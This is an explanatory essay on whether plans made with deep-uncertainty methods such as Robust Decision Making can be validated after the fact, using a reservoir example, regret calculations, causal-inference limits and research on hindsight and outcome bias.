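# Whether decisions made under deep-uncertainty methods can be validated after the fact

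## Deep-uncertainty methods and what validating them would mean

Deep-uncertainty methods are planning methods for decisions that have long-term consequences and no trustworthy forecast. Planners use them to look for a plan that does acceptably across many possible futures, rather than the plan that would be best if a single prediction came true. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed several of the best-known methods, and analysts have since applied them to water supply, flood risk, energy and national defence. Advocates hold that these methods lead to better decisions than forecasting does. That is hard to check, because only one future happens and nobody carries out the rejected plan.

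Under the usual definition, from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the model that links actions and outside forces to results, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Disagreement alone is enough, so a river authority faces deep uncertainty if its two experts are each certain but disagree on one of these. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014) compares this to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between ignorance that people can reliably quantify and ignorance that they cannot. People can reliably quantify the chance of a car crash because there are ample records of crashes, but they cannot do the same for land use several decades from now.

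### Two ways to plan a reservoir

Suppose a water utility has to decide whether to build a reservoir. The reservoir will last for generations, and whether the region needs it depends on rainfall, population growth and the price of imported water.

Forecast-based planners settle on a best estimate or a probability distribution of the future, then pick the best plan for it. The utility's experts agree on supply and demand in 2050, find a shortfall, and size the dam to close it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They acknowledge that it works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise they expect either gridlock, in which the parties argue over projections instead of discussing solutions, or overconfidence, in which the parties choose a plan that fails once the future departs from the forecast.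 Kalra and colleagues use the example of a dike, which can turn out to be too low for the actual sea level or higher than necessary. A reservoir can likewise be too small or too large.

Robust Decision Making (RDM), RAND's method, works in the opposite order, starting from a plan, often the one the utility already has. Stakeholders write down their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, and the relationships among these. Analysts then run the plan through a simulation model hundreds or thousands of times, each time under different assumptions, to produce an ensemble of futures. Statistical software searches the results for the plan's failure conditions, meaning the combinations of circumstances in which it misses its goals. The group looks for changes that would repair the plan in those conditions, weighs their costs, and repeats the process until it settles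 on a plan.

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California wrote a long-range plan to raise its use of groundwater by 75 percent and of recycled water by 600 percent, without considering climate change. RAND began helping the agency revisit the plan in 2007. Lempert and colleagues report in the 2013 brief that the analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, and in nearly 120 of them its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by 10 percent or more, the amount of it that percolates into the aquifers dropped by 3 percent or more, and climate change hit imported water harder than expected. Otherwise the plan did reasonably well.

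The agency's managers then wanted to know what they had to do immediately and what could wait. An adaptive plan specifies which actions to take now and which later observations will prompt others. RAND's analysts simulated a version in which the agency kept its near-term actions, checked the gap between projected supply and demand every five years, and took corrective action whenever the gap exceeded a preset size. The gap is the signpost, the quantity planners monitor, and the preset size is the trigger. That one change reduced the number of high-cost cases from nearly 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage up front, which reduced the number to 25.

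Signposts go back to assumption-based planning, an earlier RAND method that Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. A planner lists the assumptions behind an existing plan, asks which could fail within the planning period, and sets signposts to warn of failure. The planner also chooses shaping actions, which make an assumption more or less likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For the reservoir, paying households to install efficient taps would be a shaping action, and buying the land for the dam before deciding to build it would be a hedging action.

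### Regret

Analysts often compare plans by regret: how much worse a plan does, in a given future, than the best available plan for that future. If *C*(*p*, *f*) is the total cost of plan *p* in future *f*, then

$$R(p,f) = C(p,f) - \min_{q} C(q,f)$$

where the minimum runs over all the plans *q* under consideration. Take two plans for the reservoir. One is to build now. The other is an adaptive plan: buy the land, obtain the permits, expand recycling, and start construction only when demand reaches a set share of supply. The figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and include losses from water shortages.

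| | Mild future: steady rain, slow growth | Middle future: the best estimate | Severe future: long drought, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of building now | 300 | 310 | 360 |
| Cost of the adaptive plan | 60 | 350 | 460 |
| Regret of building now | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of the adaptive plan | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The adaptive utility never builds a dam in the mild future. In the severe future it reaches its trigger for building one, but the dam takes years to finish and customers run short of water in the meantime.

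A forecast-based planner who trusts the middle column builds now and expects to save 40 million. A planner who wants to minimize the worst regret chooses the adaptive plan, because its worst regret is 100 rather than 240. Both choices follow from their premises.

"Robustness" can mean either acceptable performance or small regret across the ensemble, and these are different requirements. If a plan is acceptable in a future when it costs no more than 400 million, building now passes in all three futures and the adaptive plan passes in two. If the test is instead that regret is no more than 150 million, the adaptive plan passes in all three and building now passes in two. Lempert and colleagues, in the 2003 book, describe a robust strategy as one that performs reasonably well compared to the alternatives, which is closer to the regret requirement. But regret depends on which alternatives the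 analysts include. Adding a larger dam that would cost 330 million in the severe future would raise the regret of both original plans in that future by 30 million, although neither plan would have changed.

Suppose the utility takes the adaptive plan and the drought comes. Thirty years later, an auditor finds a cost of 460 million in the books. The 360 million that building right away would have cost isn't recorded, because the utility never carried out that plan. That figure is a counterfactual, which the auditor can only infer through a model or an argument.

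### A model, a decision, a method

Someone who asks whether RDM "has been validated" might mean the simulation model, a particular decision, or the method that produced the decision. Validating each one requires very different evidence.

Validating a model means comparing its output with the world. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, repeat the conditions that James Hodges and James Dewar set in 1992: the situation must be observable and measurable, its underlying structure must stay constant over time, and it must yield enough data. A model of flow through the utility's pipes may well meet these conditions, but a model of the region's climate, housing and water prices in 2060 does not. Oreskes (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, sets a stricter limit on verification,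 arguing that the truth of a proposition can be demonstrated only in a closed system. A river basin is an open system, so a model of one cannot be verified.

Deep-uncertainty methods developed partly in response to this difficulty. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, observed that the central models of combat analysis were almost entirely unvalidated and that most would stay so, but argued that analysts could still use them fruitfully if they were clear about the logic of each use. RDM analysts accordingly treat a model run as a statement of what would follow if certain assumptions held, without claiming that they do. The models' inability to predict therefore does not refute RDM. But RDM still requires the ensemble to include a future close enough to the one that occurs for designing a policy that copes with it, and Lempert and colleagues hope in the 2003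 book that a large ensemble will. The model must also rank the plans correctly in that future. These are empirical matters that running the model more times cannot settle.

Validating a decision means showing that one utility, on one occasion, chose well among the options it had. People disagree about whether to judge the choice by its result or by what the utility could have known at the time.

Validating RDM as a method means showing that planners who use it make better choices, over a series of decisions, than comparable planners who use something else, so a single decision is not enough evidence.

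Validating one of these does not validate the others. A utility could have a perfect model of its river and still choose badly because nobody listed water recycling as an option. It could also choose well with a model that overstates rainfall by a tenth, if the error improves both plans' results equally and doesn't change their ranking. If a board tosses a coin and builds just before a drought, the good outcome doesn't show that tossing a coin is a sound way to decide. And a sound method will sometimes produce a costly plan even when the analysis has no faults, as happens with the adaptive plan in the last column of the table.

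"The method" can refer to several things. Kalra and colleagues separate the metric that planners use to compare options from the process by which they reach a decision, and point out that any process can go with any metric. A utility could follow the RDM process and score plans simply by cost. It could also arrive at an adaptive plan without RDM, for example through real option analysis, which puts a value on keeping choices open and which Kalra and colleagues discuss among the methods that begin by agreeing on assumptions. In the Inland Empire case, most of the improvement, from nearly 120 high-cost cases to about 30, came from making the plan adaptive, which a forecast-based planner with a monitoring budget might also have thought of. Evidence that adaptive plans beat fixed ones therefore supports RDM only to the extent that RDM makes planners more likely to adopt them.

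### The 1993 statement

RAND's researchers saw the problem early. In their concluding chapter, Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works. They add that monitoring a single plan over the years cannot prove it either, "unless there is a competing parallel plan".

For the reservoir, that would require a second region with the same river, weather and customers but run on the other plan, which no utility has. Even then, the comparison would supply the missing counterfactual for only one future. The adaptive plan would come out 240 million ahead in the table's mild future and 100 million behind in its severe future, so the verdict on the methods would depend on which future occurred.

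Dewar and colleagues instead judge Assumption-Based Planning by whether planners find it useful for their problems, and by that measure they call it a success. Planners in the Army's doctrine and personnel communities had used it, and the materiel and intelligence communities were studying it. Interest outside the Army was too recent to judge.

This test has some content, because a method can fail it. Dewar and colleagues report one such failure, when they tried the method on an early version of an Army modernisation plan. The plan ranked every desirable project without regard to cost, and the assumptions they could extract from it were so general that they covered almost anything that might happen. They concluded that the method needs a plan in which somebody has already made the difficult choices.

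But a method can be useful to planners without improving their decisions. Dewar and colleagues say that listing an organisation's assumptions helps to clarify its identity and mission, and planners could get that benefit even if their new plans did no better than the old ones. The people who declared the success had also built the method. The 1993 test shows only that planners took up the method, which is necessary for it to do any good but is weak evidence that it does.

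### The missing clinical trial

Kwakkel and colleagues quote the 1993 statement and look to medicine for a way round it. Doctors also need evidence for new treatments before they can safely use them widely, and they gather it from different kinds of sources. The comparison comes from Daniel Frey and Clive Dym, who applied it to engineering design methods in 2006. Kwakkel and colleagues adapt it to infrastructure planning as follows.

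| Evidence for a medical treatment | Counterpart for a planning method |
|---|---|
| Theory | Theories from fields such as decision science, political science and organisational behaviour |
| Animal models | Computational experiments that compare plans across an ensemble of futures; simulation games with students |
| In vitro experiments | Simulation games with actual decision makers |
| Natural experiments | Case studies of successful long-term infrastructure plans |
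| Clinical trials | ? |

The researchers used a simulation to compare a fixed master plan with an adaptive plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and they call this "a first source of evidence". They argue that a model can give valid evidence even if it only partly resembles the real system. This is right as far as it goes, and the same is true of animal models in medicine.

Pharmacologists have some idea how far to trust results from mice, because many drugs that worked in mice have gone on to trials in people, and researchers can see how often the two results agreed. Planning has no such record, because nobody has taken a set of plans that won in simulation, tried them against their rivals in the real world, and counted how often the simulated winner won again. Without that comparison, planners lack one source of evidence and also have no way to calibrate the others.

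The entry for natural experiments is weak for another reason. In medicine, a natural experiment compares people who happened to be exposed to something with people who were not. Case studies of *successful* plans have no such comparison group. They would look the same if forecast-based planners had just as many successes, or if adaptive planners had failures that no one wrote up.

Kwakkel and colleagues write that adaptive airport planning has not yet been applied in practice, an important reason being that nobody has shown it works. They hold that planners should have such evidence before they use a new approach, since an airport is too important to gamble on an untested idea. But natural experiments and trials both need planners who have already adopted the approach, so the problem is nearly circular. Simulation and gaming can provide evidence before adoption, which explains much of their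 appeal and is a reason to watch how much weight others put on them.

Planning researchers are not alone in this. *Evaluating Engineering Design Methods*, which also takes inspiration from the health sciences, finds no consensus among researchers on how to evaluate design methods. It reports mixed evidence of practical effect even for Quality Function Deployment, a widely used technique for turning customers' wishes into engineering requirements. When RDM's developers reviewed their progress in 2019, 25 years after the Army report, they cited a few laboratory and field evaluations but still listed fuller evaluation of the method's impact and effectiveness as future work.

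## How much one realized future can show

The auditor in the reservoir example can read the cost of the utility's plan in its books but has to guess what the other plan would have cost. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the result that a unit $u$ would have under treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ the result that the same unit would have under the alternative $c$. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

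$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and nobody can observe it, because the unit receives either *t* or *c*. Here the unit is the utility over the thirty years that actually followed, *t* is the adaptive plan and *c* is building at once. In the severe future the effect is 460 minus 360, or 100 million in extra cost. The definition also makes every effect relative to an alternative, so "the adaptive plan was too expensive" means nothing until somebody names the plan it should have beaten.

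Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. One is to treat different moments, or different units, as interchangeable. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a second earlier. That is reasonable if the room stays the same over time and the earlier trial has no lasting effect. But a dam does have lasting effects, and the same thirty years cannot be repeated. The utility could compare itself with a neighbour that chose the other plan, but it would have to assume that the two would have had the same results if given the same plan. That is hard to believe if they have different rivers and customers.

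The other way is to give up on the single unit and estimate an average effect over a population, using some units that received *t* and others that received *c*. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. Utilities don't draw their plans by lot, though, and the ones that choose robust plans may well be the ones with most to fear from drought. For the case where the true effect *T* is the same for every unit, Holland shows what the raw difference between the groups then measures:

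$$T_{PF} = T + \{E(Y_c \mid S=t) - E(Y_c \mid S=c)\}$$

*S* records which plan each unit received, and the term in braces is the difference that would have existed between the groups anyway. Suppose robust planning saves every utility 2 million, but the utilities that adopt it are in dry regions and would have spent 5 million more than the others under the ordinary plan. Comparing the two groups' actual spending would then make robust planning appear to cost each utility 3 million more.

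Holland notes that a state education director who must pick one reading programme for all first-graders needs the average effect, but that the average may be irrelevant to a particular child if effects vary widely. Similarly, an average over many utilities is the right kind of evidence about RDM as a method, but it may be of little help in judging whether one utility chose well.

### A small premium against a large loss

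Even an auditor who somehow knew both costs would learn less from one future than it seems. Suppose a robust plan costs 1 unit more than a leaner plan in ordinary futures and saves 30 units in a bad one. If the bad future has probability *p*, the robust plan's average gain is

$$30p - (1-p) = 31p - 1$$

which is zero when *p* is 1/31, about 3.2%.

| Probability of the bad future | Average gain from the robust plan | How often the robust plan looks worse |
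|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.69 | 99 times in 100 |
| 3.2% | 0 | about 97 times in 100 |
| 10% | +2.1 | 90 times in 100 |

If the chance of needing the protection is 10%, the robust plan is well worth its price, but it will still look like a waste of money nine times in ten. If the chance is 1%, the plan is a waste of money and will look like one slightly more often. In both cases, someone who observes a single ordinary future sees that the utility paid 1 unit for protection it didn't need.

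The trade-off does not depend on these particular numbers. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares robust decisions with "as-if" decisions, which treat estimated probabilities as correct. The as-if decisions did better on average over part of the range of possible probabilities. The robust decisions improved the worst case, and a moderate degree of robustness, 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, improved it most. Which kind of decision looks better afterwards therefore depends on which probabilities were true, and a single outcome is poor evidence about that.

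### How many outcomes it takes

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the outcome under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, and it is the factor by which the outcome should change the odds between them. If the first hypothesis gives the bad future a 10% chance and the second gives it a 1% chance, an ordinary outcome has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which reduces the odds only slightly. A bad outcome has a ratio of 0.10/0.01, or 10.

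An auditor who starts at even odds and then sees an ordinary future should lower the chance of the 10% hypothesis from 50% to about 48%. If the bad future comes instead, the chance rises to 91%, which still leaves one chance in eleven that the utility with the leaner plan judged the risk correctly and was unlucky.

Evidence from ordinary outcomes accumulates slowly. Each one multiplies the odds against the 10% hypothesis by 1.1, so it takes 32 independent ordinary outcomes to reach odds of 20 to 1 against it. A utility with a thirty-year planning period would need 960 years to observe that many, so anyone who wants this much evidence has to pool decisions from many places.

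Even then the tally can mislead. If the chance of a bad outcome is really 10%, a run of 32 ordinary outcomes will still occur about 3% of the time. If the chance is really 1%, there is a 28% chance of at least one bad outcome among the 32, and one bad outcome offsets the evidence from about 24 ordinary ones.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review evidence on the harms of treatments, gives a quick check for runs like this, called the "rule of three". If an event never occurs in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is 3/*n*. For 32 ordinary outcomes the limit is 9.4%, just below 10%, so the two calculations agree. But the robust plan is worth its cost at any probability above 3.2%, and lowering the limit that far takes 93 ordinary outcomes. Thirty-two would be enough to dismiss the 10% hypothesis, which is easy to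 distinguish from 1% because the two figures are so far apart, but would leave open whether the plan was worth its cost.

A run of ordinary outcomes also tests only whether the premium really was 1 unit. The saving of 30 is a model's estimate for a drought that hasn't happened, and it remains untested until one does. If the true saving were 8, the robust plan would lose 0.1 on average even with a 10% chance of the bad future.

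### Thirty-two decisions that count as three

The count of 32 assumes that the outcomes are independent. Outcomes for 32 utilities on the same river are not, because one wet decade gives all of them an ordinary future. Medical trials have the same problem when researchers recruit patients through their doctors, since patients of the same doctor tend to resemble one another. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial of doctors' advice on condom use in which the investigator needed 128 patients and had four doctors recruit 32 each. With a correlation of only 0.017 between patients of the same doctor, the 128 patients provided as much information as 84 independent ones, and the chance of detecting the effect under study fell from 80% to 61%.

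For *n* outcomes that share a cause, with correlation *r* between them, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If *r* is 0.3, 32 decisions count as only 32/10.3, or about 3, independent ones. Collecting more decisions of the same sort hardly helps, because the count can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 3.3. If *r* were 0.01, 47 decisions would count as about 32 independent ones.

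The 0.3 is an assumption. Killip and colleagues put the usual value in human studies between 0.01 and 0.02, but outcomes for one doctor's patients are much less closely linked than outcomes for utilities that depend on the same rainfall and imported water. The value for such utilities is therefore unlikely to be as low as 0.02.

The formula is also only a rough guide here. It comes from the variance of averages and researchers use it to plan trials, whereas likelihood ratios can behave differently. Under the beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes, 32 ordinary outcomes with a correlation of 0.3 move the odds by a factor of about 1.9, as much as six or seven independent ones would. That is twice as many independent outcomes as the formula suggests, but the factor is still far below 20.

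Shared causes also weaken the evidence from failures. If one drought ruins twelve lean plans in the same basin, an auditor who multiplies together a factor of ten for each failure will wrongly conclude that the question is settled. This calculation treats the failures as independent, when they mostly reflect the same drought.

Variety among the plans helps. In an example from Killip and colleagues, a trial of sixteen doctors with ten patients each has slightly more power than one of four doctors with eighty patients each, even though the second has twice as many patients. A few plans from separate river basins, hazards and decades would therefore provide more evidence than dozens from one region, and fields that record many separate outcomes provide more still.

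### Where the arithmetic is too generous

In every future so far, the two plans have had different results, if only by 1 unit. Real plans often lead to the same actions in the future that occurs. The adaptive version of the Inland Empire agency's plan departed from the fixed one only if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. Had the gap stayed small, the two plans would have produced the same pipes, the same water and nearly the same bills, differing only by the cost of a check every five years. Such a future would still count in a tally of how often droughts occur, but it would not show which plan was better.

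Long time horizons also make validation harder. Lempert and colleagues recommend near-term actions, often adaptive ones, for problems that stretch over a century, and evaluation can't wait that long. Suppose the 10% and the 1% refer to a thirty-year period and the risk is spread evenly over it. Ten quiet years then have a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which is almost no evidence. By that time the utility will have spent most of the premium on land, permits and extra storage, so an interim review will include nearly all of the cost and none of the benefit. If the climate is drying, so that the risk falls mostly in the last decade, the early years are even less informative.

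The plan may also change the future. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* quotes a 2019 definition under which deep uncertainty arises partly from the actions people take over time. A new reservoir, for example, may attract housing that uses up its water. Shaping actions, such as paying households to install efficient taps, are meant to change the future, so if a shortage never comes, the taps may be the reason. Suppose a programme of this kind cuts the chance of a shortage from 10% to 1% across many utilities. Its success will produce a long run of ordinary outcomes, which an auditor who runs the calculation above will take as proof that the danger was never more than 1%. The auditor needs to know how likely a shortage would have been without the programme, which is another counterfactual.

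The most fundamental problem is the 10% itself, because under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on any probability. An average can't be calculated without probabilities. Advocates of a robust plan that lost in an ordinary future therefore can't defend it, as they often do, by saying it is worthwhile on average if they also insist that nobody knows the probabilities.

They can still offer the break-even figure of 1 in 31, because people who would never agree on one probability for the bad future may still agree on whether it is above or below that figure. Or they can choose by worst-case regret, which needs no probability. The robust plan's worst regret is 1 and the leaner plan's is 30. But then no number of ordinary outcomes can count against the choice, because no probability entered into it.

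Disagreement about values causes a similar difficulty. Suppose everyone accepts a 5% chance of the bad future, but one group values the avoided losses at 30 units and another at 10, perhaps because the second group cares less about the farms that would run dry. The first group calculates an average gain of 0.55 and the second an average loss of 0.45. Better records of past droughts would not settle this disagreement.

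Statisticians routinely check whether a probability model fits the data, but *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) finds very little research on how to validate a loss function, the rule that sets how bad each kind of error is. It recommends that people routinely evaluate their decisions after the fact. That is good advice, but the evaluator also has to choose a loss function. Where the parties disagree about values, the evaluator should report the verdict under each party's loss function.

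### Whether the method can be shown to fail

If advocates can still call a method right when its plans lose nine comparisons out of ten, a critic may fairly ask what would count against it. The critic has a point about single decisions. Babichenko (2026) points out in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* that anyone whose decision turns out badly can argue that the alternative would have been worse, and no observation can refute the claim. Forecast-based planners can also excuse a bad outcome. When their leaner plan meets a drought and loses 30 units, they can call the drought a one-in-a-hundred event.

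A longer record does not necessarily help. Babichenko imagines a government that makes decisions, an opposition that makes its own recommendations, and an observer trying to tell which is better informed. The observer sees only the results of the government's choices. In one of his examples, the safe option always pays 2 and the risky option pays either 1 or 3. Both sides favour the safe option a third of the time. They both favour the risky one another third of the time, and it then pays 3 in four cases out of five. In the remaining third, the government plays safe while the opposition recommends the risky option, so the observer never sees what that option would have paid.

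He then constructs two worlds that both produce this same record. In one, the opposition knows more, and the risky option would have yielded 2.6 on average when the two sides disagree. In the other, the government knows more, and that average would have been 1.8. However long an observer watched, they could not tell which world they were in, because the cases that would distinguish the two are those in which nobody takes the risk. The utility's auditor is somewhat better off, because the auditor can see whether the drought came and estimate from that how the leaner plan would have done.

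Judging planners by a running score is not safe either. Babichenko also considers agents who care only about passing the test. He proves that when there are two options, no test that averages a score over many decisions can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the benefit of the best decisions. A planning agency that expects people to judge each decision by its result, a habit psychologists call outcome bias, has good reason to avoid a plan that will look wasteful nine times in ten.

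In the same model, the result changes if both sides must forecast the consequences of the action the government actually takes. The observer can then compare the forecasts with what happened, without needing a counterfactual, and in the long run the better-informed side has the smaller squared error. An RDM analysis already contains something close to such a forecast, because it names the conditions in which the chosen plan will fail and so implies that the plan will do acceptably otherwise. The analysts of the Inland Empire plan expected high costs when low rainfall, reduced percolation and climate damage to imported water came together. If costs had run far over in a decade of normal rain, the analysis would have been wrong, however a rival plan might have done.

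Even a few failures outside the stated failure conditions would therefore count against the method. Suppose analysts commit to a failure rate of no more than 5% outside those conditions, and three of ten independent plans fail there. If the analysts were right, three or more failures would occur at most about once in 87 such sets of ten. Ten outcomes can be enough here, compared with the 32 needed above, because the analysts said such failures would be rare.

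However, a share of simulated cases is not a probability, so "the plan failed in 5% of the runs outside these conditions" does not by itself predict how often plans will fail in the world. To make a real commitment, the analysts would have to state that they expect the two rates to be similar, and fix the failure conditions in advance with measurable thresholds. The Inland Empire condition that climate change hits imported water "harder than expected" is too vague unless they write down what they expected. Otherwise they can redraw the conditions after each failure to include it, and the critic's charge will be correct.

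A plan can pass this test and still be a bad buy. An oversized reservoir might never fail outside its stated conditions, yet cost ten times what the region should have paid. A second test is therefore whether the premiums add up to more than the losses avoided. Over 100 independent decisions on the terms of the worked example, the robust plans come out ahead if the bad future arrives at least four times, and behind otherwise. If the true chance of that future is 10% per decision, the plans will end up behind less than 1% of the time, and if it is 1%, they will end up ahead about 2% of the time. A net loss over the 100 decisions would therefore be strong evidence that the premiums were too high, rather than that the plans were unlucky.

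So the method can be falsified in principle, though critics are right to call it unfalsifiable when an advocate states no failure conditions and keeps no account of premiums. The test based on failure conditions is more practical than the ledger of premiums, because it needs only what the analysts predicted and what then happened to the plan the utility carried out. The ledger needs a hundred decisions that weren't affected by the same drought, and somebody has to reconstruct what the leaner plans would have cost to fill in either of its columns.

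## Judging the decision rather than its outcome

Counting failures and premiums takes many decisions, but people often want to judge just one. Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, judge a decision by the options, information and values the planners had when they made it, rather than by its result. They therefore don't have to wait for a drought. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet" and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

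On this view, the utility with the adaptive plan is accountable for what it did with what it knew, not for the extra 100 million that the drought cost it. This principle is easier to state than to apply because it is often not obvious what a good decision is, as Keren and de Bruin (2003) remark in *On the Assessment of Decision Quality*.

### What an assessor would examine

One case from Baron and Hershey's experiments is a good test. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead, and the man dies.

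| What the assessor examines | What the case shows |
|---|---|
| Options: did the physician consider the real alternatives? | The choice was between operating and ten more years with pain. The description doesn't mention drugs or a less risky procedure. |
| Information: did the physician use what was known, or easy to find out? | The physician knew the death rate and the likely benefit. |
| Values: whose did the physician use? | The man missed his work, and pain limited his travel. The description doesn't say how much he feared dying in surgery. |
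| Reasoning: does the choice follow from the rest? | If survivors live another 15 years, surgery offers 0.92 × 15, or 13.8 years on average, against 10 without it. |

Measured by average years of life, surgery is the better choice as long as the risk of death is below one in three. The decision was therefore sound on the facts given, and the man's death doesn't change any entry in the table. The entry on values is the weakest. A patient who cared above all about living through the next year could reasonably refuse the operation. If the physician never asked the man what mattered most to him, that was a fault in the decision, and it would have been just as serious if he had recovered.

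The entry on information shouldn't excuse ignorance that the decision-maker could easily have avoided, such as a physician's failure to look up the death rate. It is harder to say what a utility should have known, because another year of groundwater studies costs money and delays construction. The assessor therefore also has to judge whether the utility was right to stop studying when it did.

The reservoir decision has no agreed probability like the 8%. An assessor can check the utility's options, information and values in much the same way, but can't check its reasoning without a rule for choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities.

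### What knowing the result does to an assessor

Assessors usually judge a decision after its result is known, and psychologists have found that knowing the result distorts their judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes the result seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes the decision seem better or worse depending on the result, even when the assessor knows the exact odds.

The classic evidence for hindsight bias comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings for each. Some students were not told the ending, while others were told that one of the four had happened, which was usually false. In one group of students, those not told an ending gave a British victory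 a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Telling students that the Gurkhas had won, which was false, raised the average estimate for that ending from 21.3% to 38.4%. For all 24 endings Fischhoff reported, across six versions of the experiment, telling students that an ending had happened raised their estimate of its probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

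Fischhoff acknowledges that some of that rise could be reasonable, because people can learn from outcomes. His other two experiments are harder to explain this way. He told 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked another 94 to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. An auditor who asks what the utility's board should have expected has much the same task.

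The outcome students read about also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave great weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp setbacks, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it little. In the same way, a hydrologist's old memo about dry years will look more important after a drought.

Replications of this work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending and again found the bias, this time with 890 participants. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the average effect as 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant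 difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to this one that it may be the same study. The size of the effect is therefore unsettled, at least for short descriptions of events that readers have no stake in.

In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in jail for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people in L'Aquila. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, treats the verdict as a likely case of hindsight bias. Appeal judges later overturned most of the convictions.

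The evidence for outcome bias is firmer. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students fifteen medical decisions to rate, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable, and asked them to evaluate the thinking behind each one. The decision to perform bypass surgery averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. The researchers asked eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

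*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. The difference in the original study was about half that size, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the students in that study saw both versions and could remember their earlier answers. No group in the 2023 study read the case without an ending, so its results don't show how much of the gap came from rewarding success and how much from punishing failure. Not every form of the bias has replicated. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an effect of outcomes on how ethical people thought a decision was.

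The newer study also suggests that many people judge by results because they think they should. Only 44 participants said that an evaluator should disregard the outcome, and even they rated successes higher. Most of the others thought that the outcome should count, though some may have understood "the outcome" to mean the outcomes the physician had to weigh. A utility that defends a costly plan on the grounds that its process was sound should still expect many people to reject the defence.

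Knowing how the rejected plan would have turned out doesn't remove the bias. Baron and Hershey also described a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if told the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if told it would have paid $300. An auditor who managed to reconstruct the other plan's costs could therefore be misled by them too.

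Outcomes can still be fair evidence when a judge can't see what the decision maker knew. A bad result is then some reason to suspect a bad decision, and Baron and Hershey add that this applies especially when decision makers have a motive to hide what they knew. Once the judge has all the same information, the result is no longer evidence of that decision's quality, although it may help improve the next one. How much weight a judge should give an outcome therefore depends largely on what the planners wrote down.

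### What the planners have to write down

Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the likelihood of various results just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things that hadn't. Accounts written afterwards can also be biased. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles. The utility therefore needs to complete its file when it makes the decision.

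The file should list the options the board rejected and why. After a drought, somebody will ask why the utility didn't build a desalination plant. If the file shows that the board considered one and turned it down at a quoted price, an assessor can check the price. If the file doesn't mention desalination, the assessor can ask whether a competent board would have thought of it.

The analysts should keep the whole ensemble, including the model, the range of each assumption and any futures they deliberately left out. Suppose the drought is drier than anything they simulated. They made a mistake if they had seen evidence of such droughts and excluded them to save computing time, but they were surprised rather than careless if no study available at the time suggested that one could happen.

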